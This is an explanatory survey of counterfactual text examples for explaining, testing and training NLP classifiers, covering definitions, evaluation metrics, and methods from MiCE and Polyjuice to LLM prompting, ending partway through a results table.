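# Counterfactual Text Examples for Explaining, Testing and Training NLP Classifiers

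## What a counterfactual text is

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and reading those parameters gives little idea of why a particular review was labelled positive. A counterfactual text is a version of the review that a person or program has changed just enough to change the label. The difference between the two versions points to something the label depended on.

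A classifier labels the review "I loved this romantic film from start to finish" positive. When "hated" replaces "loved", it labels the review negative. The pair shows that the word "loved" mattered, without the need to look inside the network. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, use such pairs to explain single predictions and to test whether a classifier relies on features it should ignore. They also add the pairs to training data to try to weaken that reliance. The model whose predictions they want to explain, test or improve is called the target classifier.

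Research on counterfactual texts often uses two English datasets, IMDB and SNLI. IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. SNLI contains sentence pairs for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, the premise "A man is playing the guitar on stage" entails the hypothesis "A man is making music". Replacing "music" with "dinner" makes the hypothesis contradict the premise. Replacing it with "money" makes the pair neutral, because the hypothesis may or may not be true.

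### The closest text with a different label

The idea came to NLP from work on automated decisions about people. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that a lender could explain a refusal by telling an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant learns what the decision depended on without needing to know anything about the lender's software. The paper describes the altered case as the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs.

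Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, give the version for text. Let f be the target classifier, x the original text, y its predicted label and y′ some other label. The counterfactual text c is the solution of

$$\arg\min_{c}\ \mathrm{dist}(x,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(c)=y',\qquad y'\neq y.$$

In words: of all the texts that f labels y′, take the one nearest to x.

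Which counterfactual is "nearest" depends on how distance is measured, and the choice can matter a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average predicted grade. With unscaled squared distance, the search barely changed the exam scores and gave two students grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4, because grade-point average has a narrower numerical range than exam score. When they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, the grade-point averages stayed between 2.6 and 3.5. For text, distance is usually the number of changed words.

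Some researchers, including Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use a looser condition, f(c) ≠ f(x), which any change of label satisfies. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two labels, but they can differ in NLI, which has three. For example, an edit meant to change the label to "contradiction" that changes it to "neutral" instead meets only the looser condition.

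In practice nobody solves this problem exactly. For numerical data Wachter and colleagues minimise a sum,

$$\lambda\,(f(c)-y')^2+\mathrm{dist}(x,c),$$

and raise the weight λ until the prediction comes close enough to the target. An income can rise by a pound at a time, whereas there is no halfway point between "loved" and "hated", and the number of possible texts is enormous. Programs therefore search a small part of the space and return the smallest successful edit they happen to find. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, whose program MiCE masks words and refills them until the prediction flips, concede that the cost of the search rules out even a modest guarantee, namely that no part of the edit would have been enough by itself. Kalyvas and colleagues likewise warn that their closeness scores do not establish global minimality.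 "Minimal" in this literature generally means "small".

### Why this label and not that one

The usual argument for treating a small edit as an explanation comes from philosophy. A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but as Lipton observes in *Making a Difference*, people normally explain the fire by the spark alone, so not every cause explains. On one account, which causes do depends on an implied comparison, because people who ask why P happened are asking why P happened rather than Q. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on more than 250 social science publications, Miller (2017) considers this one of the most important findings for anyone who builds explanations of AI systems. Following Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q the foil.

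Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "She was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but useless if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. A foil also makes explaining easier. Having six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", but not enough to explain the label "beetle" on its own, because other creatures also have six legs.

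Ross and colleagues apply this idea to edits with a question-answering example. The question is where one can find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" from the question would make "on the bed" the right answer, while changing "clean" to "dirty" would make it "in the laundry hamper". The same prediction therefore has two explanations, one for each foil. Methods that only highlight the important words in a text do not specify a foil, and a reader cannot tell from the highlights what would have had to be different.

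In the formal definition, y′ is the foil. Choosing it is not trivial when there are more than two labels, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out. Ross and colleagues used the label to which the classifier gave the second-highest probability. Not all philosophers have accepted the contrastive theory. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions David-Hillel Ruben, who doubted that causal explanations are inevitably contrastive and thought that older theories could account for them if they were. The dispute matters little here because a classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so there is always another label it could have predicted.

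A more practical limit is that one counterfactual reveals only one dependency. In the law-school example, the nearest counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which is direct evidence that the network used race in scoring them. The nearest counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to their scores. Similarly, "hated" flips the prediction for the film review, but "romantic" may still have contributed to that prediction.

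### Two kinds of flip

So far "the label" has meant both the label the classifier outputs and the correct label, which is the one a competent reader would give. An edit is prediction-flipping if it changes the classifier's output and label-flipping if it changes the correct label, and it can be either or both. Two one-word edits of the review show how these can combine. Suppose the classifier correctly labels the original as positive.

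| | The prediction changes to negative | The prediction stays positive |
|---|---|---|
| **The correct label changes:** "I *hated* this romantic film from start to finish" | Sensible response | Insensitivity: the classifier misses a change that matters |
| **The correct label stays:** "I loved this *horror* film from start to finish" | Reliance on a spurious feature | Stability: the classifier ignores a change that does not matter |

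A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without determining it. If most horror films in the training set have bad reviews, the word "horror" predicts a negative review there, but not in reviews by people who like horror. A robust feature still predicts the label in new data, as "loved" and "hated" mostly do.

Ross and colleagues found what looks like a real case in IMDB. Their program flipped a prediction from positive to negative by changing the rating at the end of a review from 7/10 to 4/10, leaving the praise in the rest of the review unchanged. They take this as a sign that the classifier had learned to rely on the rating and may ignore the content. It is debatable which row this edit belongs in, since a reader might treat the rating as the reviewer's final verdict. People have to judge the correct label, which is hard when an edit makes a text contradict itself.

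Longer edits also make the table harder to interpret. If a program changes "loved" to "hated" and "romantic" to "horror" in one edit and the prediction flips, the classifier appears to have responded sensibly, but it may have reacted only to "horror". This is a good reason to keep edits small.

The method of editing determines which cells the results can fall into. A program that searches until the prediction flips finds only cases in the left-hand column, and someone still has to judge whether the correct label changed. An annotator who rewrites reviews to reverse their meaning produces only cases in the top row, and the classifier's predictions then determine which are sensible and which are insensitive. Researchers use the annotator's edits to build counterfactually augmented data, training data that pairs originals with label-flipping edits. Using the program's edits instead is risky.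 If an edit flips the prediction but not the correct label, labelling it with the new prediction would teach the next classifier the same mistake. Ross and colleagues warn against using MiCE's output this way without thought.

### Adversarial examples and style transfer

Adversarial examples also belong in the cell for spurious features. These are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, although the correct label has not changed. The best-known cases are images with changes too faint for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues remarked that the smallest change to an image that alters its classification is essentially a counterfactual, and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats adversarial examples and counterfactuals as a single optimisation problem. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues,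 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for producing the two are equivalent.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) distinguishes the two by their relation to the true label and by how far each can be from the original. For text, the true label matters more. An adversarial example has to make the classifier wrong, whereas a counterfactual text only has to change the prediction, whether the new prediction is right or wrong. For example, a paraphrase that fools a classifier achieves an attacker's goal, but it is only one of the possible findings for someone who wants an explanation.

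Wang and colleagues hold that a counterfactual should ideally change both the human's label and the model's prediction, which would admit only the top-left cell. Ross and colleagues don't require this. Their rule seems better for explanation, because the stricter one excludes the edits that expose a spurious feature, but the stricter rule is safer for training data.

Wachter and colleagues suggest, informally, that adversarial images work because they lie slightly outside the space of real images, so a counterfactual has to come from a possible world as well as a close one. Typical image attacks make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas an explanation that people can read should change only a few features. For text, a counterfactual should therefore change a few words and remain a sentence that somebody might write.

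Style transfer is the task of rewriting a text in a target style, such as making an informal text formal. Sentiment often counts as a style, so style transfer overlaps with counterfactual generation and shares some of its techniques. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by the size of the change, since style transfer may rewrite the whole sentence, but they treat them as one task when a style-transfer method also has to keep its changes small. Ross and colleagues distinguish them by label, because most style-transfer methods need labels that behave like styles, such as "negative" but not "the answer is the drawer".

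### Validity, minimality and fluency

Three measures follow from this definition: whether the label changed, how much of the text changed, and whether the result still reads like something a person wrote.

**Validity**, or the flip rate, is the share of N rewritten texts that obtain the intended prediction:

$$\text{validity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[f(c_i)=y'_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 8 of 10 rewritten reviews come out with the target label, validity is 0.8. *iFlip* (2026), a recent method for refining counterfactuals over several rounds, uses the looser count in which any change of prediction is enough. A bigger source of confusion is the judge. Wang and colleagues list studies in which f is the target classifier, a separately trained model, a vote among several models or a group of human annotators. With human annotators the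 number measures label-flipping edits, and it can differ widely from the share of edits that flip the target classifier's prediction.

Some tasks need a further condition. For example, a restaurant review may praise the food but criticize the service. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a rewrite is valid only if the predicted sentiment flips for the chosen aspect and stays the same for all the others.

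**Minimality** usually rests on the word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words that one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other. Ross and colleagues divide it by the length of the original:

$$\text{minimality}=\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(x,c)}{|x|}.$$

A lower score is better. The film review has nine words, so changing "loved" to "hated" gives 1/9, or about 0.11. Changing "romantic" to "horror" gives the same value, so scores of this sort cannot be used to distinguish the two rows of the table.

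Ross and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but the score can exceed 1 when the edited text is longer than the original. Changing "Great film" to "Great film if you enjoy watching paint dry" adds six words to a two-word text, which gives 6/2, or 3. Kalyvas and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text, which gives 6/8, or 0.75, and report one minus that figure as closeness. Others compare meaning instead of counting word changes. *iFlip* uses the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings lie near each other. A paraphrase in entirely different words can be close by this measure and distant by Levenshtein's, so readers should check which measure each paper uses before comparing minimality figures.

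**Fluency** comes in two automatic versions, and both ask how predictable the text is to a language model. Ross and colleagues use a masked language model, which guesses a hidden word from the words on both sides. They hide each word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of a word) in turn, average the model's loss, and compare the edited text with the original:

$$L(x)=-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid \text{all other words}),\qquad \text{fluency}=\frac{L(c)}{L(x)}.$$

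The target is 1, meaning that the edited text is as predictable as the original. Perplexity uses a model that reads from left to right, and looks at the edited text alone:

$$\text{perplexity}(c)=\exp\Big[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big],$$

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of c. Lower is better.

Suppose either kind of model gives each of the nine words in the original review a probability of 0.1, and an awkward substitution lowers one of these probabilities to 0.001 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss rises from 2.30 to 2.81, a ratio of 1.22. Perplexity rises from 10 to about 16.7. The ratio has the advantage of accounting for the source text. A rambling, misspelt review will have high perplexity before anyone edits it, so judging the edit by perplexity alone would penalize it for flaws that were already there. Both measures depend on the scoring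 model. *iFlip*, from January 2026, still computes perplexity with GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

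## Methods that mask words, refill them and search for a flip

A program that writes counterfactual texts has to decide which words to change and what to put in their place. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers mostly found the new words with language models that are tiny by 2026 standards. BERT and its variant RoBERTa are masked language models, T5 fills gaps that can be several words long, and GPT-2 continues a text from left to right. MiCE, a program by Ross and colleagues, uses the target classifier both to choose the gaps and to judge the results. The other methods are easiest to understand by how they differ from MiCE.

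### How MiCE finds an edit

MiCE pairs the target classifier, which stays fixed, with an editor. The editor is a T5 model that learns to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label.

To train the editor, MiCE needs a way to choose the gaps. A neural classifier turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and MiCE calculates how strongly the classifier's score for a label would respond to a small change in each of those numbers. If $z_y$ is the score for label y and $e_{i,d}$ is the d-th number in the embedding of token i, the importance of the token is

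$$\sum_d \left|\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial e_{i,d}}\right|.$$

MiCE masks the tokens with the highest values, between 20% and 55% of each text, and puts the label in front of the text. For the review "I loved this romantic film from start to finish", T5 might receive the label "positive" followed by the review without "loved" and "romantic", and learn to restore the two words. Thousands of such examples teach it which words go with which label. The labels can be the correct ones or the classifier's own predictions, so MiCE also works when the texts have no labels.

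To edit a text, MiCE again masks the most important tokens but puts the other label in front. Given "negative" and the same two gaps, T5 should now be more likely to fill in "hated" than "loved".

MiCE uses binary search to find how much to mask, between 0 and 55% of the tokens. If the search begins at the midpoint, MiCE masks 27.5% of the tokens, uses T5 to generate 15 versions and runs them all through the classifier. It tries 13.75% next if any version gets the target label, and 41.25% otherwise. It narrows the range this way over four levels. If nothing has flipped the prediction by then, MiCE keeps the three versions with the highest probability of the target label and repeats the procedure on each, for up to three rounds in all. This is a beam search, which carries forward a few promising candidates instead of only the best one.

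Binary search assumes that if masking some share of the text fails, masking less would fail too. This is reasonable but can be wrong, because T5 samples its words at random. If fifteen samples at 13.75% all fail by chance, the search moves on to masking more text, even if a successful edit exists at 13.75%.

### What each part contributes

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on RoBERTa classifiers for IMDB, Newsgroups (forum posts sorted into six broad topics) and RACE (multiple-choice questions about a reading passage, where MiCE edits only the passage). They also tested versions of MiCE with parts removed. Each cell gives the flip rate, minimality and fluency, in that order.

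| Version | IMDB | Newsgroups | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MiCE | 1.000 / 0.173 / 0.981 | 0.992 / 0.261 / 0.968 | 0.915 / 0.331 / 0.981 |
| Random gaps when training the editor | 1.000 / 0.257 / 0.958 | 0.968 / 0.378 / 0.928 | 0.799 / 0.440 / 0.953 |
| Editor not trained at all | 0.995 / 0.360 / 0.960 | 0.941 / 0.418 / 0.938 | not tested |

Even an untrained editor flips 99.5% of IMDB predictions. Ross and colleagues suggest that the search tries so many candidates that one of them usually works. Training makes the edits smaller, reducing the share of changed words from 36% to 17%. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence that an editor is good, at least on an easy task with two labels. On RACE, the choice of gaps also affects the flip rate, which drops by nearly 12 percentage points when the gaps are random. Training with the correct labels instead of the classifier's predictions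 raises the RACE flip rate to 94.5% but makes little difference elsewhere.

Labels help much only when T5 gets them during both training and the search. On IMDB, minimality is 0.369 without labels, 0.362 with labels only during the search, 0.327 with labels only during training, and 0.173 with labels at both stages. This makes sense, because T5 must be trained with labels before it can use them, and it then needs a label during the search to direct its edits toward the target class.

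A minimality of 0.173 still means changing about 35 words in a 200-word review, far more than swapping "loved" for "hated". In a related run on the same 5,000 reviews, only 902 edits changed 5% of the text or less.

A fluency score near 1 also doesn't guarantee that an edit makes sense. One of the published examples starts with a post about a baseball stadium, which the classifier had labeled "rec" (recreation). To change the label to "alt", a category whose posts in this dataset come from an atheism forum, MiCE repeatedly replaced the names of sports teams with "Atheists", so the edited post describes "The New York Football Atheists" negotiating over a stadium. Nobody would write this, but it does show that the classifier associates "Atheists" with "alt", though one or two mentions might have been enough to show that.

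### Cost, and what "minimal" leaves out

Editing an IMDB review of around 230 tokens takes about 15 seconds on average, and measuring the edit's fluency takes another 16.5 seconds. Ross and colleagues therefore used only 5,000 of the 25,000 test reviews, because processing the full set one review at a time would have taken about nine days. Most of the editing time is spent generating and labelling candidates. Each round after the first can require T5 to write 180 versions (three starting texts, four levels, 15 samples) and the classifier to label them all.

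The computation required is also why the edits are not strictly minimal, as Ross and colleagues admit. Checking directly that no smaller part of a 35-word edit would have been enough to flip the prediction would mean testing about 34 billion combinations. Undoing one change at a time would take little computation, but it would miss cases where two changes can only be undone together.

*CREST* (2023), which proposes a rival method, criticises the binary search for a different reason. It reports that optimising closeness directly can make counterfactuals less valid, fluent and diverse. If so, a faster search for smaller edits could still have these drawbacks.

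MiCE needs the classifier's gradients, so it works only with neural networks whose internals the user can access. T5 also performs poorly when MiCE masks a large share of a long text, because its original training masked only 15%. After about the 28th gap, its output tends to degrade, with the gap markers in the wrong order. MiCE handles this by merging gaps that are close together, keeping the usable part of the output and restoring the original words elsewhere.

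### Filling the easiest gap first

T5 fills gaps from left to right, so it chooses a word for an early gap before the later ones are filled. *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) introduces RELITC, which fills gaps in a different order. Like MiCE, RELITC masks the important words, trains an editor on labels and searches for the smallest share of words it must mask to flip the prediction, between 0 and 50%. Its editor is a BERT model with half as many parameters as MiCE's T5.

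For each gap, BERT gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. RELITC calculates the entropy of each distribution,

$$H=-\sum_{w}p(w)\log p(w),$$

which is low when BERT is nearly sure of the word and high when many words seem equally good. It fills the gap with the lowest entropy, runs BERT again with that word in place, and repeats until no gaps are left.

Suppose "loved" and "romantic" are again masked and the target label is negative. For the first gap, BERT might give "hated" a probability of 0.9 and "disliked" 0.1, an entropy of 0.33. For the second, it might give ten genres equal probability, an entropy of 2.30. RELITC fills the lower-entropy gap first, with "hated", and then chooses a genre. Betti and colleagues found that this order gives more fluent text than filling from left to right, especially when texts are long.

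RELITC can also work without the classifier's gradients. Its standard version finds the important words with Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's internals, but SHAP worked about as well in a small experiment. SHAP estimates a word's importance from how the output changes when the word is hidden, so it only requires querying the classifier.

Because RELITC uses BERT to fill gaps, it can put only one token in each. It can turn "good" into "bad" but cannot insert "not" before "good" or cut a clause, whereas T5 can replace a gap with a phrase of a different length. RELITC also never revises a filled gap, so a bad early choice stays. Betti and colleagues report that RELITC is faster than MiCE and makes fewer changes.

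### Greedy search guided by topics

MiCE and RELITC both need a new editor for each dataset. Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, avoid this by using BERT without further training and choosing more carefully among its suggestions. Their program, CAT, ranks the words of a text by importance and masks them in that order. It also tries inserting a mask on either side of an important word. BERT fills the masks, and CAT keeps the best few candidates and edits them again in the next round.

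CAT is unusual in how it defines the "best" edit. Chemmengath and colleagues take the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says", which a classifier put under science and technology. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" flips the prediction to business, and so does replacing "time" with "investment". They consider the edit with "jobs" more informative because it changes what the headline is about.

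To capture this preference, CAT uses 42 further classifiers, each of which scores how far a text belongs to a topic such as medicine or cryptography. Write $\zeta_i(x)$ for the score of text x on topic i, and $f_j(x)$ for the target classifier's score for label j. CAT looks for the text c that maximises

$$\max_i|\zeta_i(c)-\zeta_i(x)|-\beta\,n_\tau+\lambda\max_{j\neq y}\{f_j(c)-f_y(x)\}+\eta\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(c)-\nu\,\mathrm{Lev}(x,c).$$

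Here $n_\tau$ is the number of topics whose score changes by more than a threshold τ, and $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the probability of the text under the language model. So CAT searches for a text that changes at least one topic a great deal and few others, flips the prediction, reads naturally and needs few edits. The weights β, λ, η and ν balance these goals, and the user has to tune them once per dataset. MiCE lets the user choose the foil, but CAT's formula accepts any label other than the original.

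In its own tests on 500 texts from each of four datasets, CAT flipped every prediction and changed between 7% and 23% of the words on average. It took about twice as long as MiCE, not counting the time to train MiCE's editor.

The version of CAT that Chemmengath and colleagues tested ranks words with Integrated Gradients, so, like MiCE, it needs access to the classifier's gradients. They describe CAT as a method for black-box classifiers, but that is true only if Integrated Gradients is replaced with a method that doesn't need gradients. SHAP would probably work, since it worked for RELITC.

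CAT reports the topics to the user as part of the explanation, and participants in its user studies rated the explanations as easier to understand. Some of the topics seem implausible, though. In one NLI example, CAT changes a "chrome" sink to a "rust" one and reports that it has added the topic "space". Chemmengath and colleagues attribute this to the importance of rust in space exploration. A simpler explanation is that classifiers trained on news headlines and forum posts give unreliable scores to sentences about sinks. Chemmengath and colleagues also acknowledge that CAT's search can miss smaller edits.

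### Search with only the classifier's probabilities

*A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) describes TCE-Search, a program that needs nothing from the classifier except its probability for each label. Most of the experiments explain a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, which has no gradients for MiCE to use. TCE-Search's language models date from 2019, so its components resemble those of the earlier methods.

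TCE-Search treats counterfactual writing as a path-finding problem. It starts from the original text, and each step replaces, inserts or removes a word. Some of the new words come from a small masked language model trained separately on the texts of each class. Others come from banks of ten words that are unusually common in the target class and have the same part of speech as the word they replace. For sentiment, the method also uses a dictionary of antonyms. It then discards any candidate text whose loss under a language model is more than 1.5 times that of the original.

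The program decides which candidate to develop next using a variant of weighted A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. Each candidate t gets the score

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{dist}(x,t)+w\,\max\Big\{0,\frac{\tau-p(t)}{\tau}\Big\},$$

where p(t) is the probability of the target label and τ is the probability required, usually 0.5. The lowest score wins. The term with dist measures how far the text has moved from the original, and the other term estimates how far it still has to go.

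The weight w starts at 1, so the program at first scores edits only by how close they come to a flip. It then halves w and searches again, which favors smaller edits. For example, one unfinished edit of the nine-word review, edit A, changes one word and gives the target label a probability of 0.30, while edit B changes three words and gives it 0.45. The edit with the lower score wins. With w at 1, B wins with 0.10 against 0.40. With w at 0.5, B still wins, with 0.22 against 0.26. With w at 0.25, A wins with 0.18 against 0.28, and the program begins to explore the smaller edit.

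The user can stop TCE-Search at any time and take the best result so far, and can choose any measure of distance without retraining. Removing the word banks increased the average edit to a sentence from a film-review dataset from 0.088 of its length to 0.135, while removing the antonyms made no significant difference.

Gilo and Markovitch say that their program, TCE-Search, always returns a valid counterfactual, but this relies on a fallback. Before the search begins, the program looks through the training texts that the classifier puts in the target class and finds the one nearest to the original. If the search finds nothing closer, the program returns that text. It has the target label, but it is a different review by another person, so comparing it with the original may reveal very little about what the prediction depended on.

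Long texts are the main weakness of TCE-Search, because every extra word adds possible steps. It handles them one sentence at a time, starting with the sentence whose removal most increases the probability of the target label. Even so, on Yelp reviews of up to 256 words, its average edit distance was 0.56, about twice that of MiCE, although its texts were closer in meaning to the originals. Unlike the ordinary A* algorithm, this version cannot guarantee the shortest path, because its estimate of the remaining distance may be too high.

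### Moving vectors before changing words

There are points between the embeddings of "loved" and "hated", but not between the words themselves. Two methods use this by adjusting numbers inside a network and then turning the result back into words.

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, adjust the embeddings inside the target classifier. Their program, CLOSS, looks for new embeddings E′ that minimise

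$$\mathrm{CE}(M(E'),y')+\sum_j|e'_j-e_j|.$$

The cross-entropy term CE is small when the classifier M gives the target label y′ a high probability. The sum penalises changes to the original embeddings in a way that favours leaving most of them unchanged. The new embeddings rarely correspond to real words, so CLOSS passes them through the classifier's layers and a word-predicting layer retrained to work with those layers. It does this at each of 30 optimisation steps and collects 30 possible replacements for every position.

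The best replacements may work only in combination, so CLOSS scores each replacement with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what a player adds to a team. CLOSS tries random sets of replacements of a fixed size. A replacement's value is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that do not. For example, suppose CLOSS tests three replacements in pairs. A and B together raise the target probability by 0.6, A and C by 0.2, and B and C by 0.1. Then A has a value of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, B has 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15, and C has 0.15 − 0.6 = −0.45.

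With the default settings, this takes about 300 tests of the classifier, regardless of text length. CLOSS then runs a beam search that adds the most valuable replacements one at a time, favoring candidates with a high target probability and few changes, and stops at the first flip.

CLOSS failed on about 4% of IMDB reviews of up to 100 words when it could change at most 15% of the tokens. When it succeeded, it changed about 3% of the tokens, fewer than two in an average review. However, it needs access to the classifier's embeddings, gradients and internal layers, as well as a language model of the same type to attach to them. Like RELITC, it can only substitute words, not add or delete them.

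Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2020), in *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, leave the classifier's embeddings alone and steer GPT-2 instead. As GPT-2 writes, it stores numbers that represent the text so far and uses them to predict the next token. Their program, GYC, adds adjustable amounts to these stored numbers. It begins by tuning them until GPT-2 reproduces the original text, one token at a time. After that it tunes them further to maximise

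$$\lambda_p\mathcal{L}_p+\lambda_r\mathcal{L}_r+\lambda_H\mathcal{L}_H,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_p$ rewards staying near the original, $\mathcal{L}_r$ rewards the target label and $\mathcal{L}_H$ rewards variety among the outputs. The weights change along the way: only $\lambda_p$ counts at first, and GYC lowers it once GPT-2 can reproduce the text.

If gradients can flow from the classifier back to GPT-2, GYC uses them. Otherwise it draws several samples from GPT-2, scores them with the classifier, and makes high-scoring samples more likely using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning technique. GPT-2 needs no retraining, but GYC has to repeat the whole optimisation for every text.

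GYC's results are less reliable than those of the masking methods. According to a separately trained classifier, the label had changed in 72% of outputs for encyclopedia entries, 70% for Yelp reviews and 43% for news. Even the examples that Madaan and colleagues chose to illustrate the method include some failures. When GYC was used to change the location in "My friend lives in beautiful London", one of its three outputs was "My friend lives in gorgeous London".

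GYC is also hard to use on long texts. Madaan and colleagues say that reconstructing longer sentences takes a lot of computation, and they used Yelp sentences of at most 15 words. When Chemmengath and colleagues tried GYC on NLI, it produced no valid counterfactuals, possibly because those texts are longer. They also say that GYC tends to change the ends of sentences.

### Rewriting without a target classifier

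Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, drop the target classifier. Their program, also called Polyjuice, is a GPT-2 model that they trained on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. It learned to turn one sentence in a pair into the other, given one of eight codes for the type of change. For instance, "quantifier" turns "A dog is embraced by the woman" into "Three dogs are embraced by the woman", and "lexical" changes "embraced" to "attacked". The other codes cover negation, insertion, deletion, swapping phrases around, replacing a short phrase and changing the grammatical structure.

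A user can give Polyjuice only a sentence, add a control code that specifies the type of change, or also mark the places to change. Polyjuice chooses whatever the user leaves out. It discards an output if GPT-2 assigns it a much lower probability than the original. No part of the method includes a term for the label, so Polyjuice optimises only for resemblance to its training pairs.

To explain a prediction, a user therefore has to generate many sentences, run the classifier on them and pick out the interesting ones. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, questions whether this counts as explaining the model, because the model only filters the sentences. The doubt seems right if the aim is to find the nearest flip, since Polyjuice may not produce one.

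The lack of a target is an advantage for other purposes, because Polyjuice also produces edits that don't change the prediction. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a classifier decides whether two questions about helping a friend with depression are duplicates. Replacing "in depression" with "suicidal" in one question leaves the prediction at "duplicate", while replacing "friend" with "woman" flips it. MiCE could have found the change to "woman" but would have discarded the change to "suicidal" because it doesn't flip the prediction.

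Polyjuice doesn't aim for a particular label, so, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out, someone has to label its sentences before they can be used as training data. When Wu and colleagues had crowdworkers label them, between 40% and 63% of the sentences, depending on the task, kept the original's label. These were no use for a contrast set, which is a test set of small edits that usually change the correct label.

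*TIGTEC* (2023) objects that Polyjuice depends on existing counterfactual pairs, which many classification tasks lack. This matters mainly where a label depends on specialist knowledge, because negation and deletion work much the same way in any task. Wu and colleagues say that Polyjuice can miss changes that depend on such knowledge. They also found that it slightly favours negative words over positive ones in some contexts. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some Polyjuice outputs still contained the placeholders for blanks and had to be cleaned before people could rate them.

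### Which of them are still baselines

Gilo and Markovitch still used MiCE and Polyjuice as baselines for TCE-Search in 2024. They discussed GYC and CAT but did not test them. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (November 2024) covered MiCE and CLOSS, including a version of CLOSS without Shapley values, which did worse on every measure.

Whether later papers keep using a method as a baseline depends on its code as well as its quality. Pope and Fern compared CLOSS with adversarial attacks because in 2021 they could not find a counterfactual method with public code. Chemmengath and colleagues had code for both GYC and MiCE but had to test CAT against them on separate classifiers, because the two programs required different kinds of embeddings. MiCE and Polyjuice both came with public code, which made them easy to include.

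## Prompting large language models to rewrite the text

Unlike MiCE, a large language model (LLM) doesn't need a new editor for each dataset or gradients from the target classifier. LLMs are trained to follow written instructions, so a user can paste in a film review and ask for a version with the opposite sentiment and as few changes as possible. The result usually reads well, but the LLM has no access to the target classifier. It has learned from its training which edits would change the correct label, and those edits may not change the classifier's prediction.

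Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, give an SNLI example in which an LLM's rewrite failed to produce the intended label. The premise describes a small girl pushing a pink scooter over grass, and the hypothesis is "The girl is outside". Their BERT classifier labelled the pair neutral, and they prompted an LLM to rewrite the premise to change the label to contradiction. The LLM moved the girl indoors, which contradicts the hypothesis on any normal reading. The classifier still predicted neutral, then switched to entailment after a small rewording. A person would probably have made the same edit, and it would have failed for the same reason.

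### Plain and two-step prompts

In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) tested two prompts under the name FIZLE. Both are zero-shot, meaning they contain no worked examples. The plain prompt names the task, gives the text and the label that the classifier "correctly predicted", and asks for minimal changes to the text that would change the label. It also defines a counterfactual explanation in one sentence.

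In the two-step prompt, the user asks the LLM first to list the words that caused the label, and then to change as few of them as possible. For "I loved this romantic film from start to finish", the LLM might list "loved" and replace it with "hated". The list is a guess, because the prompt contains no information about the classifier except the label it assigned.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested seven LLMs against classifiers based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The classifiers covered IMDB, SNLI and AG News, a set of news articles on world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. Each cell gives the flip rate and the edit distance as a share of the longer text's length.

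| LLM and prompt | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 99.6% / 0.23 | 84.4% / 0.28 | 78.0% / 0.15 |
| GPT-4, two-step | 97.2% / 0.14 | 82.4% / 0.23 | 73.6% / 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 99.6% / 0.56 | 90.1% / 0.55 | 79.4% / 0.16 |
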